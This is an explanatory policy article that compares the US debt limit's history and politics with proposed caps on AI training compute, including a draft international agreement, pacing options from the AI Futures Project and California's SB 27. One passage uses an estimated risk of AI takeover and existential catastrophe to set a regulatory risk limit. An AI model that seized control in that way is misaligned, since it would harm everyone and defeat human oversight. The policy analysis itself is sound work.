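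These sums are small for the federal government, which paid $1.05 trillion in net interest in fiscal 2026, or about $2.9 billion a day. The eight impasses together cost less than it paid in interest every hour and a half. GAO's estimates leave out any lasting loss of confidence in Treasury securities and the losses to private investors, some of whom had to sell threatened securities at bad prices. GAO's model may also understate the effect. In 2013 the return on the most exposed bills jumped by more than five times the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, which was then close to zero.

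Many investors now have written plans for an impasse and avoid securities that mature near the X date. GAO found less disruption in other markets after 2013. Some investors still buy the threatened securities because they expect Congress to act in time. The measured costs therefore reflect delays that most investors expect Congress to resolve in time, and are weak evidence of what would happen if it did not.

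### The credit downgrades

All three major credit rating agencies have removed the United States' top rating. Standard & Poor's was first, on 5 August 2011, three days after the Budget Control Act became law. It said that the act's savings were too small to stabilise the debt. It also said that American policymaking had become less stable and predictable, and that politicians were using the debt ceiling and the threat of default as bargaining chips.

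Fitch followed with its own downgrade on 1 August 2023, two months after Congress had suspended the limit. It expected the public finances to worsen over the next three years, and pointed to a high and growing debt and a long decline in the quality of governance. Its main example of that decline was the repeated debt-limit standoffs. News reports tend to simplify this reasoning. *US government could face default risk as soon as July, analyst projects*, a 2025 Reuters story, states simply that the 2023 showdown hurt the country's rating.

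Moody's cut its rating on 16 May 2025, during another impasse. It attributed the cut to more than a decade of rising debt and interest costs that successive presidents and Congresses had failed to reverse, not to the debt limit. The other two agencies had partly blamed fights over the limit, and all three blamed the growth in debt that the limit is supposed to restrain.

### Forecasts of an actual default

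The United States has never gone past an X date without an increase or a suspension, so estimates of the damage come from economic models. In 2023 the research firm Moody's Analytics forecast that even a short breach would eliminate about 2 million jobs. In its more severe forecast, the economy would shrink by 4%, nearly 6 million people would lose their jobs, share prices would fall by as much as a third, and household wealth would drop by $12 trillion.

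Nobody can check these numbers against experience. They could be far too high if the Treasury kept paying bondholders and Congress raised the limit within days, or too low if investors stopped treating Treasury securities as safe. But to decide how to vote, legislators only need to believe that default would be much worse than an unpopular vote.

### Why Congress gives way

A legislator with the deciding vote on an increase will support it when leaving the limit in place would harm her more than voting to raise it. The harm from voting yes, through attack advertisements and angry supporters, stays about the same throughout an impasse. The harm from leaving the limit alone is close to zero at first, because the Treasury is still paying every bill, but rises steeply as the X date approaches. She therefore has good reason to wait. President Obama signed the 2011 increase on 2 August, the day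 the Treasury expected to exhaust its extraordinary measures, and a suspension on 17 October 2013, again the Treasury's deadline.

Much of the government shut down on 1 October 2013 because Congress had failed to pass spending bills. In a shutdown, agencies lose the authority to take on most new commitments, but work such as protecting life and property continues. Congress let the shutdown last 16 days and ended it in the same law that suspended the debt limit. It has let shutdowns happen many times since. Pringle reported that Congress was trying early this month to avoid the fourth shutdown of President Trump's second term. The same legislators, with the same disagreements, regularly miss the deadline for spending bills but have never missed the one for the debt limit. The most likely explanation is that a default would be disastrous, while a shutdown is only unpleasant.

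Political scientists call the result of doing nothing the *reversion outcome*. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a vote in which one person, the agenda setter, makes a proposal that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, they get the reversion outcome. The setter might be a school official who wants as large a budget as possible. Under majority rule, the official needs the support of the median voter, whose preferred budget falls in the middle of all voters' preferences.

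Suppose that the median voter wants a budget of 50 and dislikes any other figure in proportion to its distance from 50. If rejection would leave the schools with nothing, she is 50 away from what she wants. A budget of 100 is no further away, so she will accept anything up to 100, twice what she would have chosen. If rejection would leave a budget of 40, she is only 10 away, and will accept no more than 60. As long as the reversion outcome is no higher than what she wants, the rule is:

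largest budget she accepts = 2 × what she wants − reversion outcome

If the reversion outcome is 50, she accepts no increase. If it is 40, she still accepts one, so a tolerable reversion outcome limits how much the setter can get but does not by itself stop an override.

Oregon provided a test. Before 1987, many school districts there would have received little or no local levy money if voters rejected the levy. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply reduced officials' power to win large budgets by threatening voters with the loss of funding.

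If Congress doesn't raise the debt limit, the outcome is worse than a small budget. A senator who wants to raise the limit by $1 trillion would accept an increase of up to $2 trillion if rejection merely meant no increase. But rejection also means default, which she might consider as bad as a $10 trillion increase. She would then accept any increase up to that amount. An outcome this bad makes some override nearly certain, whatever legislators think of the debt. Leaving a compute cap in place would have quite different consequences, so the pressure to raise it might also be different.

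The same reasoning explains why the fights are so bitter. If refusing would do the other side too much harm, whoever controls the bill can attach demands to it, as House Republicans did in 2011 and 2023. According to Ma, Wall Street expects Democrats to ask next year for more money for housing and for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The model predicts that the limit will rise, but not what concessions will be made in return. President Trump can veto the bill, so each side can block the other and neither is a pure agenda setter.

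The basic model also assumes a single vote, whereas congressional leaders who lose a debt-limit vote can bring another bill the next day. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their analysis to a series of elections and to uncertain turnout. The basic model also assumes that everyone knows what will happen if the proposal fails, but legislators do not know exactly when the X date will fall, and they disagree about how bad passing it would be. A member who believes that the Treasury could pay bondholders first and delay everything else has less reason to give way. Members may also care less about the damage than about which party gets the blame, which the model leaves out.

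Each of these gaps could lead to an accidental default if both sides wait for the other to give in and neither does so in time. Thirteen impasses without a default are reassuring, but they don't show the risk is negligible. If each had carried a 5% chance of default, the country would still have had about an even chance of getting through all thirteen.

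## Whether the debt limit has restrained borrowing

Congress has never let the debt limit stop the government from borrowing for long, but lawmakers who want smaller deficits can demand concessions in return for raising it. If those concessions have produced real savings, the limit has changed behaviour even though Congress keeps raising it. An increase in the limit accompanied most of the major deficit reduction agreements since 1980, according to CRFB. But some of those agreements saved much less than promised, and it is often unclear whether the limit led to the agreement or lawmakers just put the increase in the same bill.

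### What lawmakers got for raising it

The table lists the main budget laws that also raised or suspended the limit, with estimates from CRFB and CBO of what each would do to deficits or debt. For suspensions, it gives the increase that followed.

| Year | Increase in the limit | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $175 billion | No estimate, only targets for a balanced budget by 1991 |
| 1990 | $915 billion | Nearly $500 billion less over five years |
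| 1993 | $600 billion | Nearly $500 billion less over five years |
| 1997 | $450 billion | $125 billion less over five years, $425 billion less over ten |
| 2011 | $2.1 trillion | At least $2.1 trillion less over ten years |
| 2018 | $1.5 trillion | $418 billion more over ten years |
| 2019 | $6.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion more over ten years |
| 2023 | $4.7 trillion | $1.5 trillion less over ten years |
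| 2025 | $5.0 trillion | $4.1 trillion more |

House Republicans won the savings in the 2011 and 2023 laws from Democratic presidents. The laws of 2018, 2019 and 2025, all signed by President Trump, added to the debt. At face value, these five laws promised to save $3.6 trillion and added $6.2 trillion to the debt. The debt limit didn't cause most of the added debt, since Republicans would have wanted their 2025 tax cuts anyway. But the limit can also give leverage to people who want to spend more, as it did for Pelosi in 2019.

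The 2023 estimate relied heavily on what later Congresses would do. Most of the savings came from caps on annual spending in 2024 and 2025, and the forecast assumed that spending would then grow from that lower level. Even if everyone had kept to them, informal side agreements would have brought the total savings closer to $1 trillion. In 2025, the next law to raise the limit added more than twice as much to the debt as the 2023 law was supposed to save.

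### The deficit targets of 1985

In the summer of 1985 the deficit was about 5% of the economy and the Treasury needed a higher debt limit. Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings amended the debt-limit bill to include a plan for balancing the budget within six years. The resulting Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set a maximum deficit for each year and left Congress and the President to work out how to meet it. The Act did not itself reduce the deficit, as the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) explains.

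Officials forecast the coming fiscal year's deficit each August. If the forecast was more than $10 billion above the target and Congress didn't fix the problem by October, the President had to order automatic spending cuts, known as a sequester. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes, but Social Security, Medicaid and many others were exempt. One of the act's sponsors later said the aim was to frighten Congress into a compromise, never to trigger the cuts.

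In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the procedure because it let the head of GAO, an official of Congress, tell the President what he had to do. Congress was also finding the targets harder to meet than it had expected. In September 1987, in another debt-limit bill, it gave the job to the President's budget office and relaxed the targets.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
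|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |
| 1992 | – | 28 | 290 |
| 1993 | – | 0 | 255 |

The original targets allowed total deficits of $532 billion from 1986 to 1991. Actual deficits came to about $1,169 billion, more than twice as much. The deficit did fall by a third in 1987 and stayed near that level for two more years, and the threat of automatic cuts may have contributed.

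Part of the problem was that the law tested an August forecast of the deficit rather than the actual deficit. The government could pass the test by moving payments outside the period or selling assets, neither of which improved the budget for long. In October 1989, when automatic cuts of more than $16 billion were about to begin, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that politicians had become masters at appearing to meet the targets while borrowing continued unchecked. Hollings, whose name was on the law, complained that "we're using it as a shield to hide behind."

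In 1990, Congress replaced the deficit targets with a budget deal that cut the deficit and added rules to protect the savings. Caps limited the spending that Congress approves annually, and a "pay-as-you-go" rule required lawmakers to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefit increases. These rules applied to decisions that Congress controls, whereas the targets applied to the deficit, which a recession can raise whatever Congress does. Congress extended the rules in 1993 and 1997 and let them lapse in 2002. CRFB thinks they helped produce the budget surpluses of the late 1990s.

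### The spending caps of 2011

The Budget Control Act was more ambitious. It allowed the limit to rise by $2.1 trillion and was meant to reduce deficits by at least as much between 2012 and 2021. CBO expected caps on annual spending to save $935 billion. A committee from both chambers was supposed to find the rest, but it failed to agree, so a second round of cuts took effect automatically. These lowered the caps by a further $724 billion and reduced spending on some programmes outside the caps.

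Congress soon began to give the money back. Gullo (2019), in *Discretionary Appropriations Under the Budget Control Act*, told the Senate Budget Committee on behalf of CBO that budget deals had raised the caps by $63 billion in 2013, $80 billion in 2015 and $296 billion in 2018. A fourth deal, in August 2019, raised the caps for the last two years by about $320 billion. Together the four deals restored $759 billion. A separate law had lowered the caps by $12 billion, so the sum for the whole decade is:

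$11,260 billion in original caps − $736 billion in later cuts + $759 billion in increases = $11,283 billion

Congress eventually raised the caps by slightly more than the second round of cuts had lowered them. But the cuts restrained spending for a while. From 2013 to 2017 the caps totaled $231 billion less than the levels set in August 2011, and they did not exceed those levels until 2018.

The $759 billion is 36% of the $2.1 trillion in deficit reduction expected from the act, though the comparison is inexact because the caps limit what agencies may commit to spend, not the deficit. NTU's *Rest In Peace, Budget Control Act* puts the loss at 39%, partly because higher spending also adds interest. Cuts outside the caps lasted longer. Congress first scheduled them to end in 2021 but had extended them to 2029 by the time of the 2019 deal, which let it spend more immediately and promise savings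 later.

The caps also had exemptions. Congress could exceed them by any amount if it and the President designated the money for overseas military operations or emergencies. By early 2019, exemptions of all kinds had allowed $984 billion of extra funding, including $723 billion for overseas operations. Much of the overseas money would have been necessary under any budget, since the United States was fighting in Afghanistan. But as Gullo testified, about $50 billion a year of it paid for lasting activities that belonged in the Pentagon's ordinary budget. That is roughly $400 billion over eight years. If that counts as money given back, Congress returned more than half of the promised savings, though some of these costs were probably in the war budget before the caps existed.

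Changes in one part of the budget can also offset savings in another. The Congressional Research Service calculated in *The Budget Control Act of 2011 as Amended* (2015) that laws passed since August 2011 had added $1.5 trillion to deficits for 2012 to 2021. This total excludes the two largest increases in the caps, which came later.

Lawmakers created the caps in exchange for raising the debt limit. Three of the four deals that later raised the caps also suspended the limit, including the last one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019* (2019). The other deal, in 2013, followed budget talks that Congress had arranged when it suspended the debt limit that October.

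### Whether the limit caused the deals

Even the savings that lasted may not be due to the debt limit. CRFB says causality "has moved in both directions": sometimes the limit prompted a deal, and sometimes Congress added a debt limit increase to a deal it was making anyway.

The 1990 agreement looks like the latter. After a run of short extensions, Congress put the long-term increase in the final law. It also put increases in large budget laws in 1993 and 1997. Investors may have mattered more than the limit in those years. Ryan Kimmel, a strategist at an investment firm, told Roll Call that interest rates were generally much higher in the 1990s and that creditors forced lawmakers into several big deficit-reduction deals (*‘Unsustainable’ fiscal path, debt limit fight awaits Congress*).

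The 1985 act is harder to classify. Large deficits worried both parties, committees had been working on budget rules since 1981, and President Reagan favoured the plan. But the three senators were able to attach it to the debt-limit bill, which Congress had to pass. Without that bill, the plan might have died in committee like many others.

The evidence that the limit mattered is strongest for 2011 and 2023. In both years Republicans held the House while Democrats held the Senate and the White House, and the President had little reason to accept deep cuts except to avoid default. The Senate Budget Committee describes the 2011 act as a compromise that exchanged a higher debt limit for lower spending. But House Republicans could also have pressed for cuts by refusing to pass the annual spending bills, at the risk of a shutdown. That would probably have won some savings, though they may have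 been smaller, so only the savings beyond those can be attributed to the limit.

Nobody can observe the same Congress without a debt limit, so whether the limit has restrained borrowing can't be settled. Comparing the years before and after 1917 would not show its effect. For most of the country's first 130 years, Congress borrowed in wars and depressions and then paid down the debt, while since the 1960s it has run deficits almost every year, a change the limit did not cause. Comparing suspensions with periods when the limit applied would not isolate its effect either, because Congress chooses when to suspend it, often in the same law that changes spending.

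No study seems to isolate the federal limit's effect on total borrowing. The nearest evidence comes from the American states, most of which have debt limits in their constitutions. In a comparison published in 1996, Roderick Kiewiet and Kristin Szakaly found that states borrowed less if their constitutions banned debt, capped it at a dollar amount or required voters to approve it. States that instead required approval by a large majority of legislators borrowed more than states with no limit at all, perhaps because leaders had to win the extra votes by granting favours.

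The finding that states with strict debt limits borrow less is only loosely relevant to Congress. States whose voters dislike debt may be more likely to adopt strict limits, so that attitude, rather than the limits, could explain the lower borrowing. Legislators can also get around a limit by setting up public authorities that borrow separately. And a state legislature usually cannot change a constitutional debt limit alone, whereas Congress can change the federal limit by passing an ordinary law.

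It is easier to say how large the effect could have been. The limit was $14.3 trillion just before the 2011 act and $28.4 trillion when the 2019 suspension ended ten years later. Suppose that the debt limit deserves all the credit for the 2011 act and that 60% of the promised savings survived, as NTU's figures imply. The debt would then have been about $1.3 trillion higher without the limit:

$1.3 trillion ÷ ($28.4 trillion + $1.3 trillion) = 4%

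If all of the $2.1 trillion had survived, the figure would be 7%. Both figures are generous, because they ignore the other laws that Congress passed in those years and assume that Republicans would have won nothing without the debt limit. So in the decade that began with its most successful use, the limit probably reduced the debt by a few per cent at most. That is still hundreds of billions of dollars, but it is too small a reduction for the limit to count as a hard cap.

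### The case for keeping the limit

In 2005 the law professor Anita Krishnakumar published a long defence of the debt limit. She conceded that it had not stopped borrowing from growing but believed it had slowed the growth. She argued that companies and campaign groups lobby hard for particular programmes, while hardly anyone lobbies for future taxpayers. A vote on the limit makes members of Congress confront the total debt, and because they expect voters to notice, some will support budget reforms to make up for voting to raise the limit. The vote also gives members outside the party leadership a chance to talk about the debt, which they seldom get in the rush to finish a budget.

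Her examples are weaker than the argument. One was a 1979 debt-limit law that required the budget committees to prepare plans for balancing the budget in 1981 and 1982, but the 1982 deficit was $128 billion. She also pointed out that Congress sometimes approved less than the President wanted, as in 2002, when it allowed $450 billion instead of $750 billion. But it had to raise the limit again the next year, by much more. A smaller increase brings the next vote forward but does not by itself reduce borrowing.

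Krishnakumar also argued that, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to borrow, letting the Treasury borrow without limit might give away more of that power than the courts should allow. A President could understate the cost of a programme, knowing that the Treasury could borrow whatever it turned out to need. The obvious reply is that Congress would still decide how much to tax and spend, and the Treasury could spend the borrowed money only on what Congress had authorised.

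Critics said that lawmakers used the debt limit to force through unrelated laws. Krishnakumar checked the 42 laws that raised the limit between 1978 and 2002. By her count, thirty had no added provisions, five made small changes to the debt-limit law itself, three contained budget reforms, and only four dealt with unrelated matters. This is a good answer to the critics, but it also undermines her own case, because more than three of the laws should have contained reforms if the limit regularly pushed Congress into reform. She counted the laws of 1990, 1993 and 1997 among the thirty because the increase was one part of a budget bill. Counting them as reforms instead would raise that total to six, or one in seven.

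Events since 2005 have weakened her defence. She counted two real debt-limit crises, in 1985 and 1995, and expected the second to discourage others because the public had blamed Congress. But the Treasury has had to use extraordinary measures in at least ten separate periods since 2011, by CRFB's count. She also thought that Congress could not use the limit to force a President to accept laws he opposed, since presidents had vetoed such bills in 1980 and 1995. House Republicans did roughly that in 2011 and 2023. She wanted the limit to restrain borrowing, but the largest savings that anyone can plausibly credit to it came from these confrontations, whose danger she had played down.

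Some lawmakers still see raising the debt limit as a chance to restrain borrowing. Representative Lloyd Smucker, a leading candidate to be the senior Republican on the House Budget Committee, told Roll Call in September that Congress should slow the growth of the debt when it next raises the limit. CRFB holds a similar view but insists that nobody should threaten default to achieve this. Slowing the debt without that threat is hard, because a President who dislikes the proposed cuts can just ask for an increase with no conditions.

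### Abolishing or redesigning it

GAO and CBO have both recommended repealing the limit. Democratic representative Brendan Boyle argues that it endangers the country and does not make Congress stop and examine the nation's finances (Boyle 2024). His bill would let the Treasury Secretary suspend the limit for up to two years at a time. Congress could stop a suspension only with a disapproval resolution like those of 2011, so the limit would bind only if the President or two-thirds of each chamber wanted it to.

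Boyle told Roll Call that he would insist on his proposal or something like it in any debt-limit bill. He doesn't want to help Trump with a temporary extension and then watch Republicans use the limit against the next Democratic president. He is in line to chair the Budget Committee in January and may well have some influence. Senate Republican leader John Thune said in November that his party probably lacked the votes in either chamber to raise the limit alone, according to Political Wire's *Thune Punts the Debt Ceiling to the Democrats* (2026). Trump, who would also like to scrap the limit, has asked for an increase this year that would put off the next X date until after he leaves office.

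Other reformers would keep a limit but change what it measures. If the limit were a share of the economy, as CRFB has suggested, the permitted amount would rise with the country's ability to pay. Debt held by the public is now about the same size as the economy, roughly $32 trillion. If Congress fixed the limit at 100% and the economy grew by 4% a year in cash terms, the extra room would be:

100% × 4% × $32 trillion = about $1.3 trillion a year

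The deficit is about $2.0 trillion, so the debt would be about $700 billion over the limit after one year. Congress would no longer have to raise the limit just to keep up with inflation and growth, which is an improvement. But if a recession shrank the economy by 2%, the limit would fall by about $640 billion just as tax receipts dropped and spending on benefits rose. Congress would need an exception, like the one in the 1985 act that let it suspend the deficit targets when growth was very weak, and would have to decide when to use it.

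Other proposals would tie the limit to the budget vote. Congress could raise the limit automatically when it adopts a budget, as the House did under the Gephardt rule, or require any expensive bill to include the increase it makes necessary. Members would then vote on borrowing while they could still change it. *You Can't Fix This Stupid Law* (2015), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, argues that such fixes either move the problem to another equally damaging point or amount to repeal. A limit that always rises to match the budget cannot restrain borrowing, and the threat of default remains if Congress can pass the budget and still refuse the increase.

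Krishnakumar opposed folding the increase into the budget for another reason, that members already have too little time to read budget bills and would pay even less attention to the debt. She preferred a separate vote every November or December, with a statement of what the new borrowing would pay for. The 2025 tax law supports her doubts about combining the two. Republicans voted on the new debt and the higher limit in a single bill, with the cost visible, and passed it.

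CRFB has also suggested replacing the debt limit with limits on future obligations, meaning what the government promises to pay later. Such a limit would apply before anyone was owed money, so enforcing it would not require a default. The annual spending caps of 1990 and 2011 worked this way for part of the budget. Congress could have left them in place without missing a payment, but it raised them after 2013.

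## What proposed compute caps would limit and who could change the number

A compute cap would stop a developer before training began, so officials could enforce it without causing a default. The 2011 spending caps could also be enforced without a default, but they did not hold, so how hard a cap is to change matters too. Raising the debt limit takes an act of Congress. Several proposed compute caps would be much easier to change, because their designers expect the right number to change and want someone to be able to update it quickly.

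Some proposals cap the size of any single training run, while others limit how much of its computing power a company may use to develop better models. Several bills that people discuss alongside them include a compute figure but don't cap compute.

### Limits on a single training run

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil made an early proposal for a hard cap in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). The main provision of their draft treaty bans developing AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computing power. The draft also calls for negotiations on an international agency to enforce the ban.

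Unless a treaty sets its own procedure, an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. If nine of ten members agreed to raise the cap and one refused, the nine would still be obligated to the tenth to keep to the old cap. That would make a treaty cap harder to raise than the debt limit. But a country that wanted to train larger models could leave the treaty. American presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties without a vote in Congress, so a president acting alone might be able to end US participation in a cap that two-thirds of the Senate had to approve.

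A later draft agreement sets specific numbers, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The Institute, a nonprofit, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. Its agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval, and the agreement's governing body could monitor and pause them. Post-training, in which a developer refines an already trained model, would have a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP.

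People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, however large, and could refine them up to the lower cap. The agreement also allows exemptions for work such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

The cap would start at 10^24 FLOP, well below what leading developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, though neither was the most advanced model of its time. A training run at the cap would cost only about $1 million, so the ban would immediately affect many organisations besides the largest companies.

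### Why the Institute chose 10^24

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose a low number out of caution, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers have formulas that predict some aspects of a model's performance from its training compute, but the formulas apply only if methods and data stay the same, and both keep changing. The Institute compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake.

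It also expected better methods to make the cap looser before the agreement even began. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and thinks recent progress has been faster. It imagined the agreement taking effect in one to two years. By then, a run at the cap would be worth more in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better methods:

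10^24 × 3 = 3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year

10^24 × 3 × 3 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP after two years

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B both fall between these figures. So a cap that looked far too strict when the Institute proposed it would have allowed models about as capable as these by the time it applied. The agreement would also restrict research into better methods, partly to keep the same compute limit from allowing more capable models later.

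Ease of enforcement was a reason to choose a higher number, because inspectors are more likely to notice a run on 100,000 chips than one on 1,000. The Institute gave this less weight. It calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the size of cluster that the agreement would monitor, would need 730 days at their full rated speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, they would need five years, but they could reach 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks. The ban looks much easier to enforce than the duty to seek approval for smaller runs, and the Institute concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters that small.

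The agreement lets its members modify the thresholds "as needed", and the Institute expects future negotiators or regulators to do so. The Institute's explanation of the numbers does not give a voting rule. If every member had to agree, one country could keep the cap at 10^24 FLOP, but if a simple majority were enough, a few governments with large AI industries might gather the votes to raise it.

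It is hard to avoid giving someone the power to revise a compute cap. If training methods improve, the cap has to fall to give the same protection, and if models turn out to become dangerous only at much higher levels of compute, a low cap would needlessly deny people useful AI. But a clause that lets a body lower the cap will usually let it raise the cap too, unless the drafters rule that out.

### Limits on a share of a company's computing power

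In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development. A week later, in August, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a list of options.

Its main compute option uses minimums. A company would have to spend at least, for example, 70% of its computing power on running models for outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes. What remains is an R&D compute cap, a limit on the share of a company's computing power that may go to developing frontier AI:

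100% − 70% − 25% = 5% for developing more capable models

The large share for customers would let companies keep earning money from their existing models. Research done with the safety share would have to be published because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company that used this share to improve its models would fund the work and hand the results to its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it to 25% only if the arrangement produced useful safety work and not much else. Even then, it assumed in its modelling that the safety research would speed up development as much as another 5% of compute would.

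The cap is whatever the two minimums leave over, so a small change to either minimum can change the cap a lot. If a regulator lowered the customers' share from 70% to 65%, the share left for development would double, from 5% to 10%. Few voters would recognise that as doubling a cap, whereas everyone can see the new number when Congress raises the debt limit by a set amount.

The government would adjust the minimums as it measured what the newest models could do, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The proposal doesn't say which official would decide. It says the minimums would have to change because a constant share adds most of the extra time early, while models are still fairly weak, and the group most wants to slow the later stages, when AI systems do much of the research themselves. To slow those later stages, a regulator would have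 to keep tightening the cap while companies had more and more to gain from loosening it.

The same list includes a temporary pause, the strictest possible compute cap, which the government could impose by setting the customers' share at 100%. Two other options would limit something other than compute. One would forbid companies to use a model for AI research until, say, nine months after its training ended. The other would limit risk directly, for example to a 1% chance per month that a company causes an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors.

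The 1% figure comes from an example in which regulation reduces the total risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Three companies that each ran an independent 1% risk every month would reach 40% in about 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 0.40

The AI Futures Project would prefer a risk limit if assessors could apply it well, since it would reward companies for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. But it worries that companies would press the assessors for low estimates and that a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A compute share is easier to check and applies to every company alike, but officials have to keep changing it. A risk limit could stay the same for years, but nobody knows how to measure the risk well.

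A cap on the share of computing power used for development also restricts companies differently from a cap on the size of training runs. Suppose a company can perform 10^28 operations a year. A 5% cap would let it use 5 × 10^26 for development, all in one run if it chose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement would forbid that run but might allow hundreds of small ones. If the company doubled its computing power, a 5% cap would let it do twice as much development without any change to the rule, just as a debt limit set as a share of the economy would rise as the economy grew. Companies would have less reason to ask for an increase, but the cap would also restrain them less.

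### California's SB 27

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would put a cap of this kind into state law. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator, introduced it on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors include the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest but did not name them.

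Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe SB 27's terms in *Analyzing SB 27*, written for the AI Futures Project. They support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, but also criticise it at length. From 1 April 2027, the bill would limit the percentage of its computing power that a "very large frontier developer" could use for frontier AI research and development (R&D), which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The limit would cover any company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past 12 months, counting both computing and pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

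The bill leaves the percentage blank. If a company now uses 60% of its computing power for frontier R&D, a cap of 70% would change nothing, a cap of 50% would cut its R&D compute by a sixth, and a cap of 5% would cut it by eleven-twelfths. Until legislators set the percentage, people who support or oppose the cap may have very different laws in mind.

The 10^25 FLOP figure helps determine which companies and models the bill covers. It is not a cap, because a company could train a model above it as long as its total R&D stayed within the permitted share.

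SB 27 would also make companies wait before using a new model for their own frontier R&D. The wait would start when the developer last changed the model. During the wait, the developer could still test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. SB 27 leaves the length of the wait blank too. Lifland and colleagues like combining the cap with the wait because the cap would slow development immediately, while the wait would matter more once AI systems were doing most of the research.

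They also explain the early starting date. One of them thinks there is an even chance that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers by May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. If they are right, a cap that began in 2028 would come too late to slow that change as intended.

Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, but Lifland and colleagues note that independent verification of compliance would start only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator could not audit companies in the meantime. By contrast, the federal debt limit has had audited figures for decades.

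Only the Attorney General could enforce the law, by asking a court to fine a company or order it to comply. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage is also blank. At $1 million a day, a single continuing violation would cost $365 million a year, which a company that spends several billion dollars on R&D might be willing to pay. If legislators chose 0.1%, a company with $20 billion in revenue would face up to $20 million a day.

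### Who could loosen SB 27

California's Legislature could change the cap as it changes other state laws, with a majority in each house and the governor's signature. A law passed that way normally takes effect the following January at the earliest. For a law to take effect immediately, two-thirds of each house must approve it, or 27 of 40 senators and 54 of 80 Assembly members. SB 27 would therefore normally need two-thirds to begin in April 2027. A later bill to raise the cap immediately would also need two-thirds, but a majority would be enough if companies could wait until January.

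The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's disaster response, could act without a new law. From July 2027 it could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or require companies to devote a minimum share of compute to safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the text of the new bills, thinks its powers could extend to absolute limits on AI capabilities. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which summarises Becker's press release, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing such limits.

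The office could clearly tighten the rules, but it is less clear whether it could also raise the cap. Focal News reports that the office would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter, which suggests it could move them in either direction. Mowshowitz likewise expects the government to decide where the limits move over time. Lifland and colleagues, however, mention only powers to add restrictions.

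Whether the office could loosen the cap or only tighten it may matter as much to the cap's survival as the missing percentage. If the office could only tighten it, companies that wanted a higher cap would have to persuade the Legislature, in public. If it could also loosen it, they would have to persuade an agency whose director the governor appoints, and they could try again every three months. No legislator would have to vote for a larger number. Representative Boyle's bill would give the Treasury Secretary a similar power to suspend the debt limit, but it would let Congress object.

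The next governor will be Xavier Becerra. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler has already urged him to make SB 27 a priority. Becerra would have to decide whether to sign the bill and, if he did, would oversee the office that applied it.

Officials could also override the cap without changing the percentage. The Legislature could raise the spending test from $1 billion to $10 billion so that the cap applied to fewer companies. In February 1996, Congress similarly left the debt limit unchanged but exempted some new borrowing. Only the Attorney General could enforce the cap, so an Attorney General who lost interest could leave it unenforced. Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November over its failure to secure models during testing, seems unlikely to do that, but his successors might.

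Congress could override the cap altogether. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, which no member has formally introduced, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If it became law as drafted and covered SB 27, the effect would resemble a suspension of the debt limit, except that the debt limit comes back higher, while California's cap would return at the same percentage unless the state had changed it. Companies that had expanded their R&D in the meantime would suddenly have to cut back, so they would have a strong reason to ask Congress for an extension before the three years ran out.

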